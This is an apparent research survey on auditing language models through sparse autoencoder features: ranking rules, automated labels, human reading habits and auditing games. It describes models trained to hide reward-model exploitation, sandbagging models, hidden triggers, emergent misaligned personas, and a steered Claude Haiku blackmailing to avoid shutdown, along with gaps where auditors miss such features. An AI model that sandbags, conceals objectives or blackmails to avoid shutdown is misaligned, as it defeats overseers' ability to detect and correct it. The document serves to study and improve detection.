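| 500 | 9 | 6 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 8 |

The same four of the ten features are in the top 100 under both rankings, and they are the four strongest. An auditor who read only the top 50 in the training-data ranking would have missed the toxic persona feature, which ranks 58th. Doubling the reading from 100 to 200 features would have found no more of the ten.

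A person spending five minutes on each feature could reach the last of the ten, at rank 573, in about 48 hours. But that feature's label describes first-person reflective prose, and another of the ten is labelled as miscellaneous fiction, so someone looking for malice would probably have passed over both. Steering identified them without anyone having to find their labels suspicious.

The steering step requires a behaviour that someone can already grade. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their case was fairly easy, since they knew about the misalignment beforehand, a model could detect it reliably, and the fine-tuning was short and narrow. The list of ten also excludes features ranked below 1,000, because the team didn't steer them.

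A ranking by increase also misses features that training suppressed. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* tested the 1,000 features in the same dictionary whose activation had fallen most. The one that fell furthest, which a ranking by increase would put last, is most active at the start of the assistant's replies. Strengthening it brought misaligned answers below 1% in all the misaligned models while keeping incoherent answers below 1%, which no other feature achieved. Two of the ten features that best restored good behaviour ranked 860th and 950th from the bottom, so there may well be others outside the 1,000 tested.

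A fall in activation can also indicate an improvement. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* reports that activation fell for two features, one for mystical and often harmful AI personas and one for jailbreaks that describe misaligned AIs. Anthropic took both falls as signs that the model had become better aligned.

Ranking by change also needs a control, because any fine-tuning alters many features. Researchers who partly replicated the persona study on small open models found that many misalignment-related features also rose in a copy trained on good medical advice, though usually by less. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) designs its comparison to cancel out shifts due only to the subject of the training data. It takes the 200 largest rises and 200 largest falls in each domain. The researchers then read the labels and choose features by hand,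 giving priority to those that appear in the lists for several domains.

### When strength, change and effect disagree

The invented example below shows how far the rules can diverge. The last column gives the percentage-point rise in misaligned answers when an auditor strengthens the feature.

| Feature | Average activation after training | Change since before training | Effect when steered |
|---|---|---|---|
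| Chat formatting | 8.00 | −0.10 | 0 |
| Medical advice | 3.00 | +1.50 | 1 |
| Sarcasm | 1.00 | +0.60 | 6 |
| Response to a hidden trigger | 0.02 | +0.02 | 30 |

The trigger feature fires at strength 20, but only on one token in 1,000, so its average strength is tiny. It ranks last by strength, third by change and first by effect. An auditor with time for two features would read about formatting and medical advice if ranking by strength, medical advice and sarcasm if ranking by change, and the trigger and sarcasm if ranking by effect. Steering features after ranking them by change may not help, because a team that steers only the top two never tests the trigger feature.

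Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, raise this objection to the method of the persona study. Their alternative estimates every feature's effect at once. The score of feature $i$ at token $t$ is

$$\delta_{i,t} = -(g_t \cdot d_i)\,\big((a_t - \bar{a}) \cdot d_i\big)$$

Here $a_t$ is the model's activations at that token, $\bar{a}$ is their average over many prompts, and $d_i$ is the feature's direction. The gradient $g_t$ describes how the model's loss on a given answer would change if the activations changed slightly, and a lower loss means the answer is more likely. A feature therefore scores highly if it is unusually active and strengthening it would make the answer more likely. Measuring the effect exactly would take a separate run of the model for each of about two million features, whereas one gradient is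 enough to estimate the effects of all of them.

Dupre la Tour and Mossing focus on one behaviour by sampling two answers to the same prompt, one with the behaviour and one without, and subtracting the scores. This requires only one model. They tried it on a model trained to give wrong health information, with 35 pairs of answers, and on a model that sometimes endorses users' beliefs when it shouldn't, with 148 pairs. In both cases they steered the top 100 features by attribution and the top 100 by change in activation. The attribution list contained more features that altered the behaviour, and its average effect was larger.

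The same feature ranked first for both behaviours. It responds to heated political argument, and strengthening it raised misalignment by 53% in one case and undesirable validation by 40% in the other. An auditor searching the labels for sycophancy would have had little reason to examine it.

Attribution is an approximation. It assumes that the gradient stays roughly constant as the feature goes from its current level to its average, which is wrong if the feature's effect has already levelled off. It also needs examples of the behaviour, so it can only help explain problems that auditors have already seen.

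Arad, Mueller and Belinkov propose a test that needs no such examples. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025), they list the 20 tokens that each feature's direction most directly promotes. They then strengthen the feature on a neutral prompt and check whether those tokens become likely. The output score is

$$S_{\text{out}} = P_{\text{steered}} - P_{\text{unsteered}}, \qquad P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right)p$$

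where $r$ and $p$ are the rank and probability of the highest-ranked token on the list and $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary. They also define an input score, the share of the tokens that most activate a feature that are on the same list.

Top-activating examples are a poor guide to what a feature does, because features rarely had both a high input score and a high output score. One feature that responds to the word "primary" had an input score of 0.82 and an output score of almost zero, and strengthening it either had no effect or made the model repeat "school" endlessly. A feature for hair had an input score of zero and an output score of 0.81, and it steered the model smoothly. Discarding features with an output score below 0.01 removed about 60% of them and made steering with the rest clearly more successful.

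The output score is of limited use to auditors, though. Features in the middle layers scored low on both measures, and the dictionaries in the persona study and in Anthropic's system card come from middle layers. A persona feature may well act through many later features without promoting any particular word.

Direct steering can also miss features if the strength is wrong. In *Look Before You Steer*, between 2.7% and 46% of the tested features, depending on the layer, did not respond even at the highest setting. The first round of the persona study used a single strength, so it may have rejected features that needed stronger steering.

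A concept can also be split between several features, only one of which ranks highly. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that choosing the top features by a statistical score alone was not the best method for steering. Features whose directions were similarly close to that of a probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's activations, tended to steer about equally well. So when auditors find an important feature, it is probably worth checking its near-duplicates further down the list.

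### Downstream connections

Auditors sometimes have a few features with similar labels and examples and need to know which one matters. In a post in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026) give the example of a model that answers a question about the colour of grass. Several features for green are active. Inhibiting one changes the answer to "Red", while inhibiting another has no effect.

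Their method looks at which later features each candidate promotes or suppresses, and ranks these connections by strength, weighted by how often the two features are active together. The green feature that had shown no effect was connected to features for hexadecimal colour codes. When the researchers asked the model for the hex value of green, inhibiting that feature changed the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, the code for blue. A feature's effect, and any ranking based on it, therefore depends on the prompt.

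The researchers tested the method on 10 groups of three to five look-alike features. In each group, only one feature changed the model's answer to a given prompt when inhibited. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the candidates from most to least likely to be that feature. The researchers placed the correct feature in every position twice to average out the effect of presentation order. They scored each ranking as (correct feature's rank − 1) / (number of candidates − 1), which is 0 for a perfect answer and 0.5 on average for a random guess.

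| Evidence shown for each feature | Normalised rank of the right feature |
|---|---|
| Top-activating examples | 0.457 |
| Examples and promoted tokens | 0.446 |
| Examples and downstream connections | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

With examples alone, the model scored 0.457, which in a group of five corresponds to an average position of 2.8, only slightly better than the 3.0 expected from guessing. Adding the connections improved the score to 0.355, an average position of 2.4, but this gain is modest and was measured on ten groups.

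Goel and colleagues also applied the method to several features related to desperation, using a scenario in which Claude Haiku 4.5 learns that it will be shut down and has the chance to blackmail the person responsible. Haiku normally recognises the scenario as a test and refuses. Only one feature had connections that suggested experiencing and acting on desperation, while the others connected to features for discussing it. It was also the only one that made the model commit blackmail when strengthened. With so few candidates, steering them all would have given the same answer. The method would be more useful for a list too long to steer, but nobody has tested it at that scale yet.

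### Published cut-offs

The table compares where each team cut its list. In several cases, the software or another model did most of the reading.

| Audit or study | Dictionary size | Ranking rule | Cut-off | Who read the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | over 1 million | rise in activation | top 10 on each set of texts | researchers |
| *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* | – | strength and frequency | top 20 | researchers |
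| *AuditBench* | 65,536 | strength | top 50 at each token | an AI agent, after filtering |
| Dupre la Tour and Mossing | about 2 million | attribution | top 100, all steered | researchers, one feature in detail |
| Cywiński and colleagues | – | specificity | 200 in some trials | a language model |
| Replication of the persona study on Llama | 131,072 | similarity to the overall change | top 200 | researchers, with a model's labels and scores |
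| *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* | – | rise and fall in activation | top 200 each way per domain | researchers, from labels |
| Wang and colleagues | 2.1 million | rise in activation, then steering | 1,000 steered, 10 kept | researchers |
| OpenAI, assistant features | about 2 million | fall in activation, then steering | 1,000 steered, 10 kept | researchers |

The 200 features in the Llama replication are about 0.15% of the dictionary, and the ten in the persona study are about 0.0005%. The cut-offs are all round numbers, and none seems to come from an estimate of how many relevant features lie below it. The persona study is unusual in publishing enough ranks for others to make a rough check.

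### How far down the list people read

Auditors may not look carefully at the 200th feature even if the cut-off is 200. Research on search engines has found a strong position bias, meaning that people click far more often on results near the top. This is partly because better results tend to come first, but experiments that change the order show that the same result also gets more clicks when it is higher up.

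The cascade model is a simple explanation. It assumes that a person starts at the top and, after each item, either stops or goes on to the next. If the probability of going on is always $q$, the chance of seeing the item at rank $r$ is

$$P(\text{seen}) = q^{\,r-1}$$

With $q = 0.98$, a person reads 50 items on average, and sees the item at rank 50 about 37% of the time and the item at rank 200 less than 2% of the time. These chances are sensitive to $q$, rising to 61% and 14% at $q = 0.99$.

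With a $q$ of 0.98, an auditor has an 83% chance of seeing the persona study's toxic persona feature, which is 10th on the original list. The chance falls to 32% in the ranking on training data, where the feature is 58th. The auditor has a 17% chance of seeing the "sarcastic advice" feature, which is 89th on the original list.

It is unclear whether anyone has measured $q$ for lists of features. The studies in the table give the point where they cut the list, which doesn't show how far or how carefully people read. Tools that let users sort features could collect this data. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes one such tool, SAEfarer, which shows features in a table that users can rank and filter, along with how often each feature is active and how often the model makes mistakes when it is. The pilot study focused on usability and had five PhD students,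 very likely too few to estimate position bias reliably.

Auditors probably read further down a list than people using a search engine, who usually want one good result. An auditor is supposed to find every serious problem and may have a quota to read. But an auditor who finds a suspicious feature at rank 5 may stop there and spend the remaining hours investigating it, just as people in the original cascade model stop when they find something satisfactory.

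Order and length may matter for AI readers too. Goel and colleagues rotated their candidates for this reason. Cywiński and colleagues worried that 200 feature descriptions at once would degrade their small auditor's performance, so they split the task into several stages.

A team can reduce position bias by giving its members different orders. Suppose four auditors each read a list of 200 features with $q = 0.98$. If they all use the same order, the chance that at least one of them sees the last feature is 7%. If each gets a separate random order, the chance is 68% for every feature. But shuffling also lowers the chance for the feature at rank 10 from near certainty to 68%, so it only makes sense if the ranking is not very informative. A team with more confidence in its rankings could sort each person's list by a different rule. In the invented example, an auditor sorting by strength would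 reach the trigger feature last, but a colleague sorting by effect would start with it.

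## Reading a feature: labels, examples and what users of the tools do

An auditor reading a list of features usually reads each label first and often uses it to decide whether to open the feature's page. A good label lets the auditor judge a feature in seconds, but a vague or wrong one effectively hides the feature.

### How a language model writes and scores a label

In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) describe a procedure that has become common. They ran the model under study on 10 million tokens of web text and recorded where each feature was active. For each feature, they gave Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, 40 snippets of 32 tokens each, with the active tokens marked and their strengths listed. Llama then wrote a short description of what the snippets had in common.

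The next step tests that description on other text. In the older test, called simulation, a second language model reads the label and a new passage and predicts how strongly the feature is active at each token. If $s_t$ is the prediction at token $t$ and $f_t$ the true activation, the score is the correlation between them:

$$r = \frac{\sum_t (s_t - \bar{s})(f_t - \bar{f})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (s_t - \bar{s})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (f_t - \bar{f})^2}}$$

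A score of 1 means that the predictions rise and fall exactly with the feature, and 0 means that the label was no help.

Simulation takes a lot of compute, so Paulo and colleagues introduced tests that need less. In detection, the scoring model reads the label and decides which snippets activate the feature. In fuzzing, it sees snippets with some tokens marked and decides which snippets are marked correctly. The researchers used 100 snippets that activate the feature, spread evenly from its weakest activations to its strongest, and 100 that do not. They also had people rate how well 81 labels fitted the text. These ratings correlated at 0.69 with the fuzzing scores and 0.59 with the detection scores.

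Current versions of automated labelling differ mostly in the details. In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (Dugan, McDougall and colleagues, 2026), a small Google model wrote each label from 10 documents. The same model then used the label to predict how strongly the feature would respond to each of 50 documents, and the researchers dropped features that scored below a threshold.

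Any such procedure depends on the text the examples come from. In a dictionary of about 131,000 features for Google's Gemma 2 9B, Paulo and colleagues found that 15% never fired in their 10 million tokens and another 15% fired at most 200 times. On text closer to what the SAE was trained on, only 1% never fired. They also expected 32-token examples to be too short for features that track something over a longer passage. So a feature for a rare trigger, or for a persona the model keeps up through a conversation, could easily get a poor label.

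### The cost of labelling a whole dictionary

Paulo and colleagues put the cost of writing labels at $200 per million features. The table scales their 2024 prices to the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary. All the prices are for Llama 70B except the one for the embedding score, which uses a small model to measure how similar a label is in meaning to each snippet.

| Step | Per million features | 12 million live features | All 34 million features |
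|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the labels | $200 | $2,400 | $6,800 |
| Embedding score | $500 | $6,000 | $17,000 |
| Detection score | $5,900 | $71,000 | $200,000 |
| Fuzzing score | $6,800 | $81,000 | $230,000 |
| Simulation score, cheaper version | $36,000 | $430,000 | $1.2 million |

Almost any team can afford to generate the labels, but checking them by detection costs about 30 times as much. The embedding score is the only really cheap check, and its correlation with people's ratings was just 0.32. Using a stronger scoring model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, would have raised the cost of detection to about $660,000 for the live features alone. A developer could still afford that, but having people check 12 million labels is not feasible.

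### The label as a filter

Auditors use labels to skim a list and to search a dictionary. Neuronpedia, for example, lets users search its feature labels. A search for "deception" will find features with labels close to that word, but will miss a deception feature labeled "dialogue in fiction". It would also have missed the feature in OpenAI's persona study whose label describes first-person reflective prose.

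Suppose that 100 features in a dictionary matter for the verdict. The ranking rule puts 80% of them on the reading list, and 70% of those have a usable label, meaning one that would make an auditor stop and look. The share that the auditors can notice by reading labels is then at most

$$0.80 \times 0.70 = 0.56$$

Of the 100 features, 20 are not on the list and 24 are on it under labels that give a reader no reason to stop. Skimming more carefully cannot recover any of these 44. The remaining 56 are an upper limit, because people will skim past some good labels too. A perfect ranking rule with the same labels would raise the limit to 70. Keeping the current ranking rule but having usable labels on 90% of the listed features would raise it to 72.

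The team can find some of the 24 by opening features with unremarkable labels and reading the examples. If it opened a random tenth of those features, it could expect to find two or three. It can also run a suspicious piece of text through the model and look at which features are active. This search doesn't use labels, but it returns hundreds of features for each token, and the auditor will probably skim their labels to decide which to read.

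### When the strongest examples mislead

The text that activates a feature most strongly can suggest a concept that the feature does not track elsewhere. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, showed this for single neurons in BERT, an early language model from Google. In a collection of online questions, the sentences that activated one neuron most strongly were about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia, they described events on particular dates, and in novels, they described people taking things out of pockets and briefcases. Someone who had only one of these collections would have given the neuron a confident and misleading label.

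Bolukbasi and colleagues examined 25 neurons and found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across four collections of text. Random directions in the model's activations produced patterns about as often as neurons did. A clear theme in ten examples is therefore weak evidence that the model uses the concept. They recommended testing every interpretation on several collections.

Researchers developed SAEs partly to avoid neurons like these, but a milder form of the problem remains. Paulo and colleagues found that labels written only from the strongest examples were concise and specific but often failed on weaker activations. Labels written from the full range of strengths covered more cases, but some were so broad that they meant little. Similarly, *CLIP-Dissect* (2022) found that its descriptions of neurons in image models matched the top 0.1% of images well, but were often only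 slightly related to images from the top 1% and 5%. The weak activations may be the important ones for an auditor. For example, a feature could activate strongly on spy novels and weakly whenever the assistant gives a slightly misleading answer, and its label would probably mention only the novels.

Some features don't activate on text written to fit their labels. *SAEExplainer* (2026) gives two examples of wrong labels. One feature had a Neuronpedia label about web development instructions, but text generated from that label did not activate it at all. The feature responds to the programming language Dart instead. Another has a label about third-person singular verbs but responds to the word "Hates" in film titles. These cases were chosen to demonstrate the paper's own labelling method, so they don't indicate how common such errors are.

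A label that is too broad can also get an excellent score. Suppose a feature labeled "chemistry" responds only to one nerve agent and is active in one snippet out of 10,000. If 2% of all snippets are about chemistry, a scoring model that relies on the label will accept every active snippet and wrongly accept about 2% of the inactive ones, for an accuracy of 99% on a test with equal numbers of each. Yet only one chemistry snippet in 200 activates the feature, and an auditor looking for chemical weapons might well skip a feature with that label. A harder test would use inactive snippets on similar subjects, and Paulo and colleagues agree that the choice of inactive examples needs work.

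### Mixed meanings, arbitrary boundaries and effects on output

Some features have no single correct label. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) describes a feature in a Gemma 2 model for which the labels "coding snippets and equations" and "terms related to medical research" fitted about equally well. A pipeline that writes one label per feature will pick one of them, and a search for the other label will miss the feature.

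An accurate label can also leave out exceptions. In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) report a feature that is active on words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but not on "state", which has its own feature. Each label looks fine on its own, and the exception becomes apparent only when someone compares the two features. If a deception feature had similar exceptions, an auditor who relied on it would miss those cases and couldn't tell from the feature's page that they were missing.

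The standard procedure describes the text that activates a feature, which may reveal little about what the feature does. Paulo and colleagues found one that makes Gemma 2 9B produce words to do with reputation, although the text that activates it has no simple theme. For such features they wrote labels from the change in the model's output. They scored each label $z$ by how much easier it is to guess after reading text that the model wrote with the feature strengthened:

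$$S = \mathbb{E}\big[\log p(z \mid \text{steered text})\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\log p(z \mid \text{ordinary text})\big]$$

Features that scored poorly on fuzzing tended to score slightly better here, so some features that seem meaningless may have the wrong kind of label. A feature's downstream connections can provide similar evidence. Labels of this kind are more valuable than their rarity suggests, because an auditor is usually more interested in what the model will do than in what it has just read.

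### Whether scores show which labels to trust

If scores were reliable, auditors could use them to skip badly labelled features or send them to a person. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) tested the scores' reliability on about 250 features from each of two models. It repeated the labelling and scoring with different random draws of examples, different text collections, another model writing the labels, and reworded labels.

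Drawing different random examples hardly changed the average scores, but it did change the scores of individual features. Lasting differences between features accounted for only 18% of the variation in detection scores in one model and 7% in the other, and for about none of the variation in simulation scores. Two lists of the ten best features out of 250 would share 0.4 features on average by chance, and for three of the four scores the actual overlap was close to that or lower. Detection scores changed much less when a different model wrote the labels, so the choice of examples seems to matter more than the choice of labeling model.

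These collections had only about 320,000 tokens each, compared with 10 million for Paulo and colleagues, and larger ones might give steadier scores. Even so, a team that discards every label that scores below a cutoff on a single run is probably discarding some features by chance.

Features with low scores can also carry useful information. Dugan and colleagues used SAE features to build classifiers that detect AI-written text, set to wrongly flag 5% of human texts. On one unfamiliar test set, the classifier using publicly released SAEs caught 82% of the AI-written texts with all features, but 61% with only the well-scored ones. Part of this drop may come from using fewer features. SAEs that they had trained further on similar text showed no drop, so the effect of removing low-scored features depends on the SAEs used.

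High automated scores can be unreliable too. In their study of 16,384 features from Gemma 2 9B, Kim and colleagues compared experts with a rule that used only automated measures. Of the features that had no coherent pattern according to a reference set, the rule accepted 58% as well explained and recognised 10% as incoherent. The three experts recognised between 67% and 87%. However, the rule accepted 84% of good labels, while the experts accepted 55% to 75%. One author settled the reference answers after reading a language model's reasons, so they are careful judgements but can also be wrong.

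### Agents that test and revise labels

A language model can also check a label by experiment. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando built an agent that starts from an ordinary label and writes 12 prompts that should activate the feature if the label is right, plus 12 similar ones that should not. It runs them through the model being audited, scores the label on seven measures and proposes a revision to raise the lowest scores. If several different labels still score about equally well at the end, it reports them all and flags the feature as having more than one meaning.

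One feature was originally labeled as being about knowledge and understanding in technology and troubleshooting. The agent found that it was about informal French. All four revised labels mentioned French, and the original ranked last of the five. Before the revision, an auditor searching for French-language features would have missed this one.

| Model running the agent | Features tested | Share where a revised label ranked first |
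|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 1,600 | 64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 300 | 79% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 60 | 83% |

These shares are weaker evidence than they look, because the original label was compared with up to four revisions. If all five labels were equally good, one of the revisions would come first 80% of the time by chance. The agent also writes the prompts that test its own labels. A fairer test would compare the original with the agent's single final choice, on prompts from another source. The French example does show that revision can fix a serious error.

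Another check is whether a model and a person independently label a feature the same way. *Sparse Readout Prism* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 91 features that appear 99 times in its figures. These features come from the matrix that turns a model's final activations into scores for each possible next token, so they are not ordinary SAE features, and the evidence for each one is a list of tokens. One author rated each feature as coherent, ambiguous or mostly about the form of a token, such as its capitalisation. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, classified the features three times from their top 20 tokens, without seeing the author's labels. The majority label across the three runs matched the author's for 81.8% of the 99 appearances.

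Some of that agreement is due to chance, because the models put 76 of the 99 appearances in the same category. All three runs agreed on 93.4% of the features, which suggests that rerunning the same model mostly reproduces its tendencies. The majority usually called a feature coherent when it disagreed with the author. The classification also doesn't cover whether a feature is relevant. The author found 85 of the 99 labels readable, but only 66 belonged to features that were relevant and pushed the output in the expected direction. A feature for "happy", for instance, added slightly to the score for "guilty" in a sentence about a jury, but its readable label doesn't explain the verdict.

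### What people do with the tools

Few studies have watched people use SAE features. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, published in September 2026, reports a pilot of the SAEfarer tool with five PhD students who already knew about SAEs. After a tutorial and some practice, each student spent 30 minutes using the tool to explore a model that sorts news articles into four topics. The dictionary had 6,144 features, so at one minute per feature, a student could look at about 0.5% of them in that time.

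The students found the rankings helpful, including the one by how often the model makes mistakes when a feature is active. But the snippets were often too short. Some students could not tell, for features with high error rates, whether the model was wrong or the article had the wrong answer attached. When a user copied a snippet into the tool's test box, the feature might not respond as before, because its activation also depends on text outside the snippet. Three of the five students wanted to search for features by the tokens that activate them, without relying on the labels. Nobody had planted a fault in the model, so the pilot can't be used to estimate how often people find one.

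The case study by Kim and colleagues is closer to audit work. Three researchers with one to three years of experience in interpretability each spent about two hours judging whether labels fitted their examples and, if not, why. Each made between 138 and 168 judgements, with an average time per judgement of half a minute to just over a minute. A classifier trained on those judgements then sorted the rest of the 16,384 features. By this estimate, between 45% and 51% of the features had labels that explained them well. If the usable share in the earlier example were 50% instead of 70%, the auditors could notice at most 40 of the 100 relevant features.

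That estimate is rough, because the classifier was much less accurate than the experts who trained it. On a scale from 0 to 1 that gives rare and common categories equal weight, the experts' judgements scored 0.60 to 0.65 against the reference answers, while the classifier's scored 0.23 to 0.29. Pooling the three experts' work raised the overall score to 0.62, from about 0.4 for each of them alone. But the test covered only the 233 features that at least one expert had judged by hand, so it shows mainly that human judgements were better than the classifier's, a benefit the other 16,151 features didn't get.

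Reading order also mattered. One expert read a summary of the automated labels before the examples. For one feature, the summary was "missing". The expert looked for that idea, found few matches and rejected the label. A closer look turned up phrases such as "citation omitted", which fit the label. This expert reversed two other decisions for the same reason, while the two who read the examples first had no such reversals. Kim and colleagues recommend showing people the evidence first, although this loses much of the time that labels are supposed to save. A team could compromise by skimming labels to choose features, then hiding the labels while someone reads the examples.

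In *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA*, Eidt and Feldhus (2026) tested whether explanations written by a language model help beginners. Eighteen computer science undergraduates used three kinds of analysis, one of which traces the features behind an answer, and answered three multiple-choice questions on each. Novices got 95% right and the most experienced students got 100%. Eidt and Feldhus conclude that the explanations helped reduce the gap between novices and experienced students. But no group worked without the explanations, and the questions may have been easy, since scores were so high. Understanding a chart is also a different skill from noticing an error in it.

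A larger experiment measured how often people find errors, but in a model's written reasoning rather than its features. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 125 people to see solutions to school maths problems displayed in one of four ways. Each person checked ten solutions and had to point out the wrong step if there was one.

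| Display | Errors found | Average time per solution |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 64.7 seconds |
| Highlighted text, one step at a time | 80.6% | about 60 seconds |
| Steps laid out like a program | 82.5% | about 60 seconds |
| Diagram of the steps | 85.6% | 57.9 seconds |

The diagram cut the share of missed errors from 26.5% to 14.4% and slightly reduced the time taken, so a better feature page might well save attention too. The rates won't carry over to feature auditing, because the solutions had four to seven steps and a definite right answer, and came from a pool in which 90% contained an error. An auditor may read a thousand harmless features for each one that matters, and often has no known right answer to check against.

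### Older experiments on finding faults

Controlled experiments on interpretability tools go back further, but they concern other kinds of explanation, mostly charts or images showing which parts of an input mattered to a model. In 2020, Kaur and colleagues observed 11 data scientists and surveyed another 197 about two popular tools for models that work on tables of data. Many trusted the tools too much, and few could accurately describe what the charts showed. In 2021, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues ran experiments with 3,800 participants. People who could see a model's internal workings were worse at noticing its large mistakes than people who saw only its predictions, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

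Other studies from this period looked at faults that users had not been told about. In 2022, Adebayo and colleagues trained image models to rely on misleading cues. They found that three types of explanation were ineffective when the user did not already know the cue, especially if it was hard to see, such as a blurred background. In 2023, Casper and colleagues planted hidden triggers in an image classifier. Tools that highlight the important parts of an image often failed to pick out the trigger, even on images that contained it. Johnson and colleagues got somewhat better results that year with software that groups cases where a model may perform badly. Fifteen users used these groups to guess where an object detector was failing, and the software helped them somewhat more than a simple baseline did.

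Over-trust and overload are likely to carry over to SAE features, because they depend more on the reader than on the kind of explanation. A fluent label is at least as easy to accept as a chart, and a feature page holds more information than most people will read. The poor results with unknown faults carry over less directly. Users have to interpret an image heat map anew for every picture, while a correctly labeled feature keeps the same meaning across texts, and an auditor can test a feature by steering. Users of the older tools also never had to choose which of millions of features to open. Blind auditing games are closer to that situation, since the teams know that a model is hiding something but not what it is.

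## What auditing games show about people and AI agents as auditors

In an auditing game, researchers train a hidden behaviour into a model, and auditors who don't know what it is try to find it. The researchers know the answer, so they can score the result. Few games have had human auditors, because experts are scarce and can play each game only once. Most of the quantitative results therefore come from AI agents, which can repeat the same audit as often as needed.

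### Human teams

In March 2025 Anthropic asked four teams to audit a model with a hidden objective. Developers often train chatbots with a reward model, a second network that predicts human ratings of answers, and this network makes systematic mistakes. Anthropic had trained the audited model to exploit such mistakes and conceal this. For example, the model added chocolate to recipes where it didn't belong.

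Three of the four teams found the objective, according to *AuditBench*. Later accounts differ on what helped them. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, attributes the successes largely to samples of the training data, and notes that the team without this data failed. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) describes teams that reached the answer by inspecting active SAE features. Both could be true, since a team can use a feature to decide what to search for in the data. Four teams, only one of which failed, are too few to tell how much each contributed.

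The SAE in that game also had an advantage most auditors would lack. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* that its training text included the documents that had taught the model about the reward model's mistakes. Its dictionary was therefore more likely to contain features for those mistakes.

Sheshadri and colleagues rebuilt the audited model from Llama 3.3 70B and examined it with a public SAE that had not been trained on those documents. They summed each feature's activation on the assistant token over many prompts and inspected the 20 features with the highest totals. One of these fired wherever the model exploited a reward-model mistake, whether it was adding a country's population in brackets or recommending a film. In the original Llama, the same feature responds mostly to chemistry and other technical text,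 so an auditor who saw only its usual top examples would have had little reason to investigate it. The researchers also knew the objective in advance and took their prompts from the data used to train the model to pursue it. They are unsure whether finding the feature would have helped an auditing team.

The UK AI Security Institute's game, described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, went much worse for the auditors. A team of three or four people received five models, two of which sandbagged, meaning they deliberately underperformed on some tests. The team had to give the probability that each model was sandbagging. To win, it had to put both sandbaggers at 90% or higher and every harmless model at 50% or lower. It had 160 person-hours in the first phase and another 80 in the second, when it could also train the models.

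| Model | Truth | Team's probability after phase one | After phase two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | sandbags on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | sandbags on one test | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | harmless | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | harmless | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | harmless | 95% | 95% |
| Correct verdicts | | 1 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

After the first phase, the team wrote that Cedar was the only model it was confident should be deployed. Tossing a coin for each model would give one or no right answers about 19% of the time, so the score doesn't prove that the team did worse than guessing, but it isn't evidence of skill either.

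Most of the errors were false alarms. The organisers had given some models harmless distractor habits to test for this. Baobab used too many double negatives and repeated the options in multiple-choice questions, while Maple sometimes switched languages in the middle of its reasoning. An automated tool for analysing transcripts also flagged Baobab's score of 49.9% on one test because it was so close to half. Yew, which had no odd habits, was a copy of a small model that the team already had as a trusted reference, padded to look larger. The team expected a larger model to do better and mistook some of Yew's ordinary failures for sandbagging. The team raised no false alarms in a 40-hour trial game where the harmless models had no distractor habits.

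More time would have helped the team reach some verdicts. In the second phase, the team trained models on a single correct answer to a test question, and Cedar's scores rose sharply. The team ran out of time before it could do this for Yew, or for the test on which Oak was sandbagging. Later analysis found that Oak's score on that test would have risen by about 35 percentage points, probably enough for the team to conclude that Oak was sandbagging.

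The team missed Cedar in the first phase for a different reason. The team's deception probes, trained to recognise dishonesty in a model's activations, gave clearly raised scores on Cedar across many tests. But the probes also reacted to double negatives in other models, and the team didn't trust them enough to act on the result. The team already had the relevant evidence, so more reading time would have helped only if they had used it to check what the probes were reacting to.

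The team had no time to train SAEs, and the researchers remained divided on whether SAEs would have helped. Their later analysis found that a feature labelled as the assistant acknowledging that its information may be incorrect was more active in Cedar on the tests than on ordinary chat. A team that read only the list of top-activating features would have missed this feature, because it was not on the list. The increase in its activity was also clearest in comparison with versions of the model that the auditors weren't allowed to see.

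### Replaying a game with agents

In July 2025 Anthropic published an investigator agent, a language model that audits another model with chat, interpretability tools and a search tool for training data. The agent found the hidden objective of the model from the March game in 13% of its runs. Its main weakness was fixating on early hypotheses, so a run that began with a wrong idea often never recovered. Anthropic then ran many agents in parallel and had an outer loop combine their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%.

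There is a simple benchmark for how much pooling should help. If each run succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, and the pooling step always recognises a correct answer, then $k$ runs succeed with probability

$$P = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

With $p = 0.13$, four independent runs have a 43% chance of at least one success, and ten have a 75% chance. If Anthropic pooled more than four runs, as "many" suggests, then the agents tended to make the same mistakes or the pooling step lost some correct answers. Both seem likely. Copies of one model with the same instructions will often start from the same idea. Practitioners interviewed for *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) also worried about how diverse and independent agent-generated tests are. Some warned that a model auditing another model may reproduce its own blind spots. Pooling more runs of the same agent would not correct a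 shared blind spot.

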